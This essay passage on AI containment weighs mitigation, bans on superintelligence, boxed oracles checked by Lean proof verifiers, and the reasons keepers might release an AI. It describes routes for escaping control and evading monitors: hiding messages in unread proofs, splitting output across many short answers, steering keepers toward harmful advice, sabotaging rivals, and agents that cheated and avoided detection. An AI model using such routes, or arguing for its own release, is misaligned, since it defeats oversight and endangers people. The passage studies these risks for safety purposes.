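Mitigation means reducing the harm when something goes wrong, as a net does when someone falls. Cappelen and colleagues count containment as mitigation, citing the guidelines by Babcock and colleagues as an example. They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals against a virus that we know an AI will release tomorrow. But they doubt that mitigation would do much against a final catastrophe, because damage is usually harder to undo than to cause, and nobody can bring back the dead.

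They also point out that mitigation can change when failures happen, which matters if the damage grows steeply over time. Suppose the damage equals the square of the year in which the failure happens. A failure certain to come in year five does 25 units of damage. If it is equally likely to come in year two or year eight, the average date is still year five, but the expected damage is (4 + 64)/2 = 34 units. A measure that only makes the date less predictable can therefore increase the expected damage.

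But Cappelen and colleagues allow an exception that fits a good box fairly well. Instead of using chalk, someone might fix handles to the rock, which make the climb safer and also give the climber something to grab as she falls. She may then fall from higher up and still land more softly, and they accept that this "could be a great idea." The nested box with alarms that Babcock and colleagues describe is like the handles, because it makes an escape less likely and also gives the keepers a chance to stop one halfway. A single barrier with no alarm is more like chalk, because it only makes an escape less likely.

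### What happens after the first fall

Holists object that the argument looks only at the first failure. Some hope that people will learn more from a serious accident than from a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. Other holists think the benefits of AI would outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues regard that position as a dangerous gamble.

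The hardest case for them is their own example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Obviously you should, even though the first attack would kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, because the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000.

They agree about the village, but answer that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that a small early disaster might prompt people to prevent a larger one. AI that looks safe might also attract more funding and bring the final catastrophe sooner. They concede that the balance is complicated.

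The argument is most vulnerable here because it depends on how people react to accidents. If a small disaster would stop companies from building the more powerful AI, a box that prevents it could do harm. If the companies would carry on regardless, the box prevents the small disaster and does no such harm. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader remarked that people seem to be rushing ahead without knowing of any promising way to align AI. If that is right, withholding the box won't stop them from building more powerful AI. Another reader, who had only skimmed the paper, complained that the main safety measure many people propose is a pause, which is more a way of holding companies back than of making it safer for them to continue.

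*AI Survival Stories*, a companion paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, suggests using AI accidents to win support for a ban on research into more powerful AI. Several philosophers have published replies. Sterri and Skjelbred think that preventing small accidents is valuable because it teaches people how to prevent large ones. They also doubt that a useful accident will happen. It would have to be bad enough to frighten people but not so bad that it was too late to act, and the companies involved might explain it away as a glitch they could fix. If the AI is planning a treacherous turn, there may be no warning. It is also hard to justify exposing people to serious harm for a ban that may never come.

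In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't support causing accidents or allowing them to happen. They want people to put more effort into turning accidents that do happen into effective policy. That is a much more modest proposal, and it gives no reason to leave the medicine designer without a box.

Rory Svarc questions whether failure is likely, arguing that the companion paper doesn't show that extremely powerful AIs will enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they didn't set out to prove this, and that their arguments only give reason to think alignment is less likely to succeed. That is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't establish the certain failure that the climbing argument assumes. However, failure in that argument includes any event with 10,000 deaths, which is a much lower bar than the destruction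 of humanity.

### Align it first, or don't build it

Many people who distrust containment conclude that developers should not build a superintelligence until they have solved alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think people might one day, in principle, build AIs smarter than humans that want good outcomes. They see no such hope for keeping an unaligned AI in a box while using it for good.

Developers who try to solve alignment first still need boxes to test their methods safely, as Babcock and colleagues pointed out. But the conclusion does rule out building a superintelligence without knowing how to align it and trusting the box to make up for that.

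Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have turned the proposal not to build into a US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to their summary, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy two kinds of AI. One kind matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or would do so after easy modification. The other could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

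The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had set rules and a review process for models. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and people could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

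Some of the people building advanced AI support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Cappelletti also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

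One difficulty is deciding what to ban. The sponsors' definition of superintelligence sets a far lower bar than most writing on the subject, because an AI would only have to match people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to forbid. Yet the medicine designer might escape the permanent ban, because it is bad at most things except virology. The new agency would then have to review it as an advanced AI, and somebody would have to contain it during the review.

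The main objection to a ban is that it has to cover the whole world. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) describes AI development as a race that no single player can stop, and in which every player has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI. If the United States stopped and China didn't, Americans would give up the benefits and still be exposed to a dangerous Chinese AI. Countries that refused to join would also expect their economies to grow faster, which would tempt the others to leave. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence partly for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he rejects a permanent ban by one country, but he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and he wants an AI agency.

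Sanders and Casar do try to deal with the problem. Their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, working with allies, and using export controls to stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. But Congress can't determine by law whether other governments would cooperate.

Competition also threatens boxing, as Vinge and Yudkowsky both argue, but it threatens a ban more. A country that boxes its AI while others don't can still get some medicines from it, but a country that is alone in banning AI gets none and has to hope that nobody else builds the dangerous kind. A ban that held everywhere, however, would spare people from having to contain a superintelligence, which even Chalmers thought they would almost certainly fail to do.

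## The case for using a confined AI only through its answers

People could keep the medicine designer in its box permanently and only ask it questions, so they would never have to decide whether to release it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that any channel wide enough for useful answers is wide enough for harm. Supporters of the plan reply that some useful answers are so short or easy to check that it hardly matters whether the AI is trustworthy.

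### The oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examine how people could use and control an oracle.

Keeping the AI's answers short would leave little room for anything else, but short answers add up. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a letter of the alphabet, because five answers have 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations and there are only 26 letters. So 5,000 questions could extract a recipe 1,000 letters long. The chemists would then be as exposed as if the AI had printed the whole recipe at once.

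They would also reset the AI after each question, so that it can't build on its earlier answers or get to know the person asking. Resets disrupt a plan that the AI develops over a long conversation, but they don't remove a habit it brings to every conversation, such as always recommending the compound that weakens the immune system.

And they would favour questions whose answers people can check, understand and, if necessary, reverse.

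Armstrong and colleagues think an oracle is probably safer than a free AI, partly because making one safe is an easier problem. Any method for making a free AI safe could also be used on an oracle, but the reverse might not be true. The keepers of a boxed AI can also choose its questions, control what it learns and wipe its memory, which they could no longer do if they released it.

They conclude that every oracle needs physical barriers, but that these aren't enough because they don't affect what people do with the answers.

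### Whether an oracle has goals

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* summarises Yudkowsky's argument that people can't avoid the problem of an AI's goals by building one that only answers questions. Any question has many possible answers and few correct ones, so an AI that reliably finds the correct ones must have some process for selecting them. That process amounts to the goal of having correct beliefs. More computing power would help the AI achieve that goal, so it might turn all the matter outside its box into computers, killing everyone.

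The last step is doubtful. A pocket calculator also picks one correct answer out of many wrong ones, and it has no tendency to acquire more circuits. An oracle becomes dangerous in this way only if it treats changing the outside world as a way to answer better. That could happen if its training rewarded long-range planning, as the training of today's AI agents does. So the argument is a good reason for developers to train oracles carefully, but it doesn't show that every oracle would behave like this.

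Luke Muehlhauser, whose classification of oracles the same entry describes, went further, concluding that a goal-driven oracle would be safe only if its goals fully matched ours, because it could deeply affect the world even through a narrow channel. A developer who could achieve that match might as well build an unconfined AI. His conclusion is plausible for an oracle that writes essays on economic policy, but one that only produces proofs for a computer to check seems to need far less than a full match with human values to be safe.

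Even an oracle that only makes predictions can influence what it predicts. If people trust it and it predicts that a bank will fail tomorrow, customers will withdraw their money and the bank will fail. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could learn to prefer self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong later suggested scoring the oracle only on randomly chosen occasions when a machine hides its answer from everyone. The oracle then earns no reward from the effects of its answers.

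### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematics has the best examples of answers that people can use without trusting their source. In a formal proof, every step is checked against the basic rules of logic, usually by a computer because there are so many steps (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). People, and now AIs, write such proofs in a programming language called Lean.

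Suppose the claim is that two even numbers always add up to an even number. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the author can write the two numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. The author then has to name a whole number that is half their sum, and names *m* + *n*. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) follows from the rules of arithmetic. If the author had named *m* × *n* instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof. Longer proofs have many such steps and can cite results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

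The kernel applies the same rules to a proof whether its author is a professor or an AI that wants to take over the world. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto for controlling AI by mathematical means, builds on this and argues that however intelligent an AI becomes, it "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", and that people can check its proofs with little effort.

Writing formal proofs used to take so much work that few people bothered. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own results.

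### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A mathematician reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to get through them.

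The maintainers of Lean and its library certified the proof the next day. They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out the week before in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog.

Buzzard would first check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Riemann hypothesis was safe from this kind of mistake because Lean's Mathlib library already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted.

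The other questions are whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) records that dozens of people ran the code and that two independent tools confirmed it proved Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on university computers, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

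None of these people had to know whether Claude was honest, and none of them had to understand the proof.

A Lean file is also a program, and a malicious one could attack the computer that runs it, so the communities ran their final checks on an inert copy of the proof. Buzzard had put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox for the same reason.

An AI could hide messages in 17 million lines that nobody reads, and the checkers would still accept the proof as long as it was valid. To prevent this, a suspicious keeper could run the checkers inside the box and let out only the word "valid". Mathematicians would then know that the hypothesis is true but not why, which is a large part of what they want to know. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof, but wrote it with the help of three AI systems, one of them Claude, and the checkers can't verify an explanation in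 English.

People also still have to read the statement, which can be long. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of which came with Lean code. Buzzard notes in a post on Xena that in roughly 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Another company, Axiom, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones.

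### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in its kernel, and a separate checker called nanoda accepted it too.

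Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concludes that a second checker adds little. Paulson knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and compares using a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when your car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

Lean's creator disagrees. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so only an out-of-date copy of nanoda accepted the disproof. Lean's developers released a fix for their bug within an hour of the report.

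De Moura has the stronger argument, but a second checker helps less than it seems to when the AI is untrustworthy. If two checkers each miss one false proof in a thousand, independently of each other, both will miss only one in a million. Those odds don't apply to an AI searching for a false proof that fools both, because it isn't choosing at random. Kumar couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

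Lean now comes with more checkers, including con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude also proved con-leche consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the checker, though not in the software that runs it. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, so Claude had written one of the programs that checked its own work. But Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's consistency proof, and other people's checkers also accepted the Riemann proof.

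### Answers that have no checker

Most of what people want from a powerful AI is harder to check than a theorem. The preferences of Armstrong and colleagues for checkable, understandable and reversible answers can also conflict with one another:

| Answer | Can people check it without trusting the AI? | Can they understand it? | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery route | Yes, by comparing it with other routes | Yes | Yes, the next day |
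| The prime factors of a large number | Yes, by multiplying them | Yes | Not if the number protected someone's secrets |
| A proof in Lean | Yes, by computer | Perhaps not for years | Not once it is public |
| A new drug | Partly, through years of trials | Often only in part | Not for patients it has harmed |
| A tax reform | Partly, years later | Roughly | Sometimes, at a cost |

Zitnik (2026) draws the same contrast in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics, people can check a proposed solution at almost no cost, often as soon as an AI produces it, so they can let the AI try huge numbers of ideas and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and researchers learn only part of what they want to know from it. If the medicine designer proposed 10,000 molecules and a laboratory needed a week to test each one, testing them one at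 a time would take almost 200 years.

The chemists would have to let the AI choose which few molecules to test, and that choice is itself an answer they can't check.

Software lies somewhere in between, because an AI can prove that a program meets a written specification, but people have to write the specification and can get it wrong. If they want a program that sorts a list but specify only that the output must be in order, an AI could prove that a program meets the specification even if it always returns an empty list.

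### Correct but dangerous answers

An answer that a checker has shown to be true can still do harm. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that its unreleased Claude models had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Codes based on lattices are secure as long as nobody can quickly solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use such codes to protect data against future quantum computers. Claude found a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these lattice problems.

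According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, the number of steps the attack needs grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each structured part of the lattice. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore all other factors, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. An attack that needed 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Increasing *n* therefore adds much less security than designers expected.

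The attack threatens nobody today, because the factors left out of that sum are so large that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts. Still, CIRG expects people to improve the attack. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report in which Anthropic said that the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in both standards.

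If the attack had been practical, it would have been dangerous because it was correct. A thief could have checked the proof in Lean and relied on the attack without trusting Claude.

The keepers won't always recognise a dangerous question, even if they refuse to ask about breaking codes. CIRG mentions other recent attacks on lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. A careful keeper might well have approved a question about that conjecture as harmless theory.

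They could also delay publishing an answer while other people prepare. Anthropic shared its results with several of the cryptographers two weeks early. CIRG advises continuing to move to the new standards, choosing the strongest versions, and designing systems so that people can replace a broken code quickly. Some results were reassuring. Claude found no better attack on lattices without the special structure, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence that codes based on them are secure.

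Keeping a result secret is hard, even for a short time. Before the paper came out, a cryptocurrency executive posted a hash of its title, a string of characters computed from the title that should not have revealed it. Tsai quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's account of how somebody recovered the title by using two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. And while a result does stay secret, only the oracle's owners can use it.

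### Whether theorems could avert a catastrophe

In a debate with Richard Ngo, another writer on AI safety, Yudkowsky considered whether an AI that only proved theorems might be enough to save the world. He was looking for a "pivotal act", a single feat big enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post, quotes him as saying that if theorems could achieve this without anyone having to explain them to humans, he would be "extremely interested", and that it would at once become the obvious line of research.

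He thought a theorem-prover might be much easier to make safe than other powerful AIs. It could use an enormous memory to search through patterns of proof, without ever thinking about mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, and said he didn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody. He evidently had no real theorem in mind that would save the world, since his example involved aliens who hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof.

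AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but not in the way he hoped. Claude is a general-purpose AI that also writes software and talks to people. If its proofs are safe to use, that is because the checker verifies them, not because the AI's abilities are limited. No one has found a theorem that would stop a reckless company from building a dangerous AI.

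The forum post proposes a less direct plan, which is to use a mathematical AI to earn more than $100 billion and spend the money on an international organisation that looks for dangerous AI research and persuades people to ban it. The AI would also help the organisation by attacking widely used codes and finding security flaws. One reader replied that these were two plans, one for making a lot of money and another for saving the world with it. The proposal also depends on the kind of correct answers that make an oracle dangerous in the wrong hands.

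### Answers that restrain other AIs

Some current projects would use an AI's answers to control other machines. The Safeguarded AI programme, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up, aims to bring something like Lean's guarantees to the physical world. For an electricity grid, people would write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of things that must never happen to it. An AI would propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that none of those things can happen in the model. A simple checker would test the proof before anyone used the proposal.

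Such a proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on. If the model ignores what a heatwave does to cables, the grid could black out even though the proof is valid. The engineers understand grids well enough to write a fairly good model, but nobody can do that for a whole human body, so the method is much less useful to the medicine designer's keepers.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a different plan, Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would try to explain the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build a safer kind of AI. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case, a structured argument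 that a system is safe, for a goalless AI that would watch other companies' models and block them when necessary. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

Used as a guard, this AI would only estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. Ordinary software would block the action if that probability was too high.

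But no kernel can check that number, and small errors would matter. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the guard catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The guard would probably stop at least nine of the harmful actions, but it would also block about 10,000 harmless ones. The company running the agent would be tempted to raise the limit until the complaints stopped. The agent would also already be acting in the world, with only the guard confined to answering questions.

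## The case that useful AI will be released and the world should prepare

Even an unbreakable box wouldn't keep dangerous AI out of the world if its owners opened it, or if another company built a similar AI and never boxed it. People who expect this would put less effort into containment and more into preparing hospitals, software companies and governments.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, set out the reasons people might have for opening the box in a 2016 series of blog posts, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, and a 2019 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. He argues that an AI could come to act freely by several separate routes, any one of which would be enough. This is his reply to critics, who often say that an AI catastrophe would take a long chain of events, every one of which has to happen.

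Suppose five routes each have an independent 20% chance of leading to a release within ten years. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Completely blocking one route only lowers that chance to 59%. This kind of calculation is easy to abuse, because anyone can add routes until disaster looks certain. The routes also aren't independent, since a cautious company would be less likely to take any of them. Sotala therefore concludes that people have to judge the plausibility of each scenario separately.

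### Reasons to open the box

The most obvious reason to expect useful AI to be released is money. Suppose two companies each own an AI that designs medicines. One keeps it in a sandbox and has chemists check every suggestion, while the other lets it order materials and run experiments through the night. If nothing goes wrong, the second company will patent most of the drugs. Sotala expects established companies to hesitate because they have a lot to lose if an AI malfunctions, but he expects start-ups to take the risk to overtake them. He cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch. Other firms continued to trust algorithms with enormous sums.

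Knight Capital risked mostly its own money. A company that risks causing an epidemic has even less reason to be careful, because it would bear only a small part of the harm and can't lose more than it owns.

Armed forces are under similar pressure. Sotala cites missile-defence systems in which a person has only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a real decision. The American military has also planned to move from weapons that fire only on a person's order to weapons that a person supervises.

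Other people might free an AI for its own sake. Sotala suggests that designers could come to see an AI as something like their child, even if they knew that it couldn't suffer. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person and published his conversations with it. Google fired him. Lemoine didn't set LaMDA free, but someone who believed the same of another AI and had access to its files might try to free it.

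Keepers may also open the box because they are confident that the AI is too weak to do harm or that its goals are good. When Sotala wrote in 2016, researchers didn't confine their AIs, since they reasonably believed that none came close to general intelligence. The medicine designer's keepers might connect it to the robotic laboratory after two years of perfect test results, which would be a terrible mistake if it was planning a treacherous turn.

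Desperate people might release an AI they know is dangerous, a case Sotala takes from James Miller. Suppose the medicine designer's owner has cancer and a 1% chance of surviving the year. She believes that freeing the AI has a 20% chance of curing her and an 80% chance of killing everyone. If she cares only about her own survival, she should free it. A government that is losing a war might reason the same way.

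In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of the book chapter, Sotala adds criminals and terrorists to the list. Better security would help against them because they would first have to get hold of the AI, but it would not stop a board of directors from deciding to release it.

### Staying in the box and giving the orders

An AI could also gain control without anyone deciding to release it, if people habitually did what it recommended. Sotala describes robots that detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. Once soldiers trust such a robot, they are in effect carrying out its orders, and giving it a gun would only remove a formality.

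Fear of blame strengthens the habit. Bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for the result, and following an AI would protect them even better. A doctor may lose her job if she overrules the medicine designer and a patient dies, but she has an excuse if the patient dies after she follows its advice.

In one scenario in Sotala's summary, Google takes strategic advice from a confined AI. The advice makes Google more powerful, then leads it to take questionable steps that make it more powerful still. The AI also writes hard-to-understand code that subtly sabotages other people's AI projects, until Google dominates the world.

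This is a problem for anyone who plans to keep an oracle and check its answers. The checks will seem most wasteful after, say, 500 good answers in a row, and by then the people who know how to do the checks may have moved to other jobs.

### How likely people are to give in

Governments have resisted temptations like these before, keeping the last official stocks of smallpox virus in two laboratories since the 1980s. But hardly anyone can make money from smallpox, whereas the medicine designer is valuable because of the same knowledge that makes it dangerous.

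The evidence is strongest for profit and competition as motives for release, because companies have already given their agents access that their own engineers would have refused a year earlier. This evidence is indirect, since those companies didn't believe the access could cause a catastrophe. For desperation and moral concern, there is little evidence beyond what people have done in other situations. But either motive would need to move only one person with the right password, and the number of such people grows with every company that builds a powerful AI.

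### Six months with the only oracle

A company that resisted the temptation to release its AI still couldn't make its rivals do the same. Sotala made this complaint in *Focus on technical solutions to x-risk rather than political or societal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. (X-risk, or existential risk, means a danger to the survival of humanity.) He wrote that even an AI that wants to stay in its box is "useless" if other people have reasons to let theirs out.

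Another participant replied that everybody who had done useful work on oracles already knew this, and that they all considered several organisations having an oracle for a significant time a "world-ending failure". The participant said they were actually trying to work out whether someone who had the only oracle for six months could use it to save the world.

Sotala answered that he couldn't find this point in the papers by Chalmers, Yampolskiy, Armstrong and colleagues, or Babcock and colleagues. Those papers discuss only whether containment is feasible, which leaves the impression that a working box would be enough. The other participant said researchers kept quiet because they saw only one route to a good outcome, which was for a single well-meaning project to gain a decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world). Saying so in public would sound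 too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

This is one person's account of what others privately believe, and that person admitted it was hard to check. Sotala found it plausible, but was frustrated that public debate was stuck on whether anyone can box a superintelligence when a much more compelling argument was available.

The reply follows from the plan. If rivals' AIs would cause a catastrophe once a six-month lead runs out, the leader has to use those six months to change something permanently. The most direct way is to stop the rivals. That might mean persuading every government to ban such AIs and then helping to enforce the ban, or breaking into other companies' computers and disabling what they have built. Yudkowsky's pivotal act is a feat of this kind. Either way, a few unelected people would decide what everyone else may build, on the advice of an AI that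 only they could examine.

Even if the leader were benevolent, outsiders would have no way of knowing it. A rival government that heard of the plan would have reason to build faster, steal the model or attack the data centre, any of which would shorten the lead. If the leader kept the plan secret to avoid this, nobody else could have agreed to it.

The leader could instead use the six months to have its AI find flaws in hospital software and design vaccines, and then give the results to everyone. This requires no power over anybody, but it protects the world only if those defences work against the AIs that rivals release afterwards.

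### Power for whoever owns the AI

Some people think a useful AI should be released because holding it back gives its owners too much power. If the medicine designer works only for one company, that company decides which diseases it studies and what the cures cost. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, warn that advanced AI could give the groups that control it overwhelming military, economic or political power, and that automation could transfer ever more wealth to the owners.

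A box by itself needn't have this effect, because the developer could keep the medicine designer in a sandbox and let 10,000 hospitals ask it questions. But the developer would still decide who gets an answer, and could cut off any hospital at any time.

Open weights would take that decision away from the developer. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, illustrates the argument in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) with an imagined dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI's help. If she uses a closed model, her questions go to a company's servers, and her government can ask the company for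 them or send a spy to steal them. If she downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her own laptop, nobody else sees her questions.

Gladstein acknowledges that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. But his dissident doesn't need the most capable model, and certainly not one that can design a pathogen. His argument is strong for publishing useful, fairly harmless models, but weaker for the ones anyone would want to put in a box. The secret police can also download the weights, and they probably have more computers to run them on.

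In July 2026 Microsoft organised *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter defending open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argue that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because such models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

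Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that laboratories selling closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks fear rules that would entrench the largest companies. Nvidia has a stake in open models because it sells the chips they run on. These interests are a reason to examine each side's evidence carefully, but they don't make either side wrong.

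### Whether a box could wrong the AI

The other argument for release as a good in itself concerns the AI's own interests. Sotala mentions it briefly, citing the philosopher David Gunkel, who raised the question of moral rights for machines in 2012. If the medicine-designing AI were conscious and wanted to leave, its keepers would be confining a being that had done nothing wrong, only because of what it might do.

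During an outbreak, officials may sometimes quarantine a healthy traveller who has done nothing wrong but sat next to a sick one, but they owe her decent conditions, a time limit and a test that could clear her. By that standard, keepers could justify boxing an AI while they test it. They would find it much harder to justify keeping an oracle boxed for ever, whatever the tests showed.

Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, or what it would want if it were. A mind that never had a body may not experience the lack of a network connection as imprisonment, and an AI that is content to answer questions might lose nothing by staying confined. Copying, resetting and deleting a conscious AI could wrong it more than confining it would, and Chalmers's reluctance to switch off his simulated AIs reflects that worry.

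If release might kill thousands of people, the AI's wish to leave can hardly outweigh their lives. The moral objection to confinement is a better reason to treat a confined AI well, or not to build one that might be conscious, than to release it. The objection could still matter a great deal in practice, because a keeper who finds it convincing might release the AI even if the objection is unsound.

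### Defences that work whoever has the AI

If people are going to release useful AI anyway, it makes sense to make the world harder to harm. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AIs exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want societies to adapt to AI in addition to controlling it.

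The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They prefer resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, to nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for limiting how many people can get hold of something dangerous. Their argument has four main steps:

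1. The knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread and the cost is falling, so limits on access will need ever harsher enforcement.
2. Limits on access are brittle. If a model leaks, a society that relied on them has nothing else to protect it.
3. An AI often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, so the better place to stop an attack is where it lands.
4. Defenders need powerful AI too, and restrictions would take it away from them while determined attackers trained their own.

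They illustrate the third step with phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks somebody into giving up a password. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud without anyone knowing whether an AI wrote the message, or which one.

The medicine designer fits this step less well. Some requests for a pathogen's design are obvious, and it helps if the model refuses them. But a chemist could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and put the answers together at home. The last chance to stop the attack might then be when a supplier receives the order for genetic material.

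In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan support their case with the history of computer security. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone has been able to download them. Defenders have used them more effectively than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Governments, by contrast, tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. They later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

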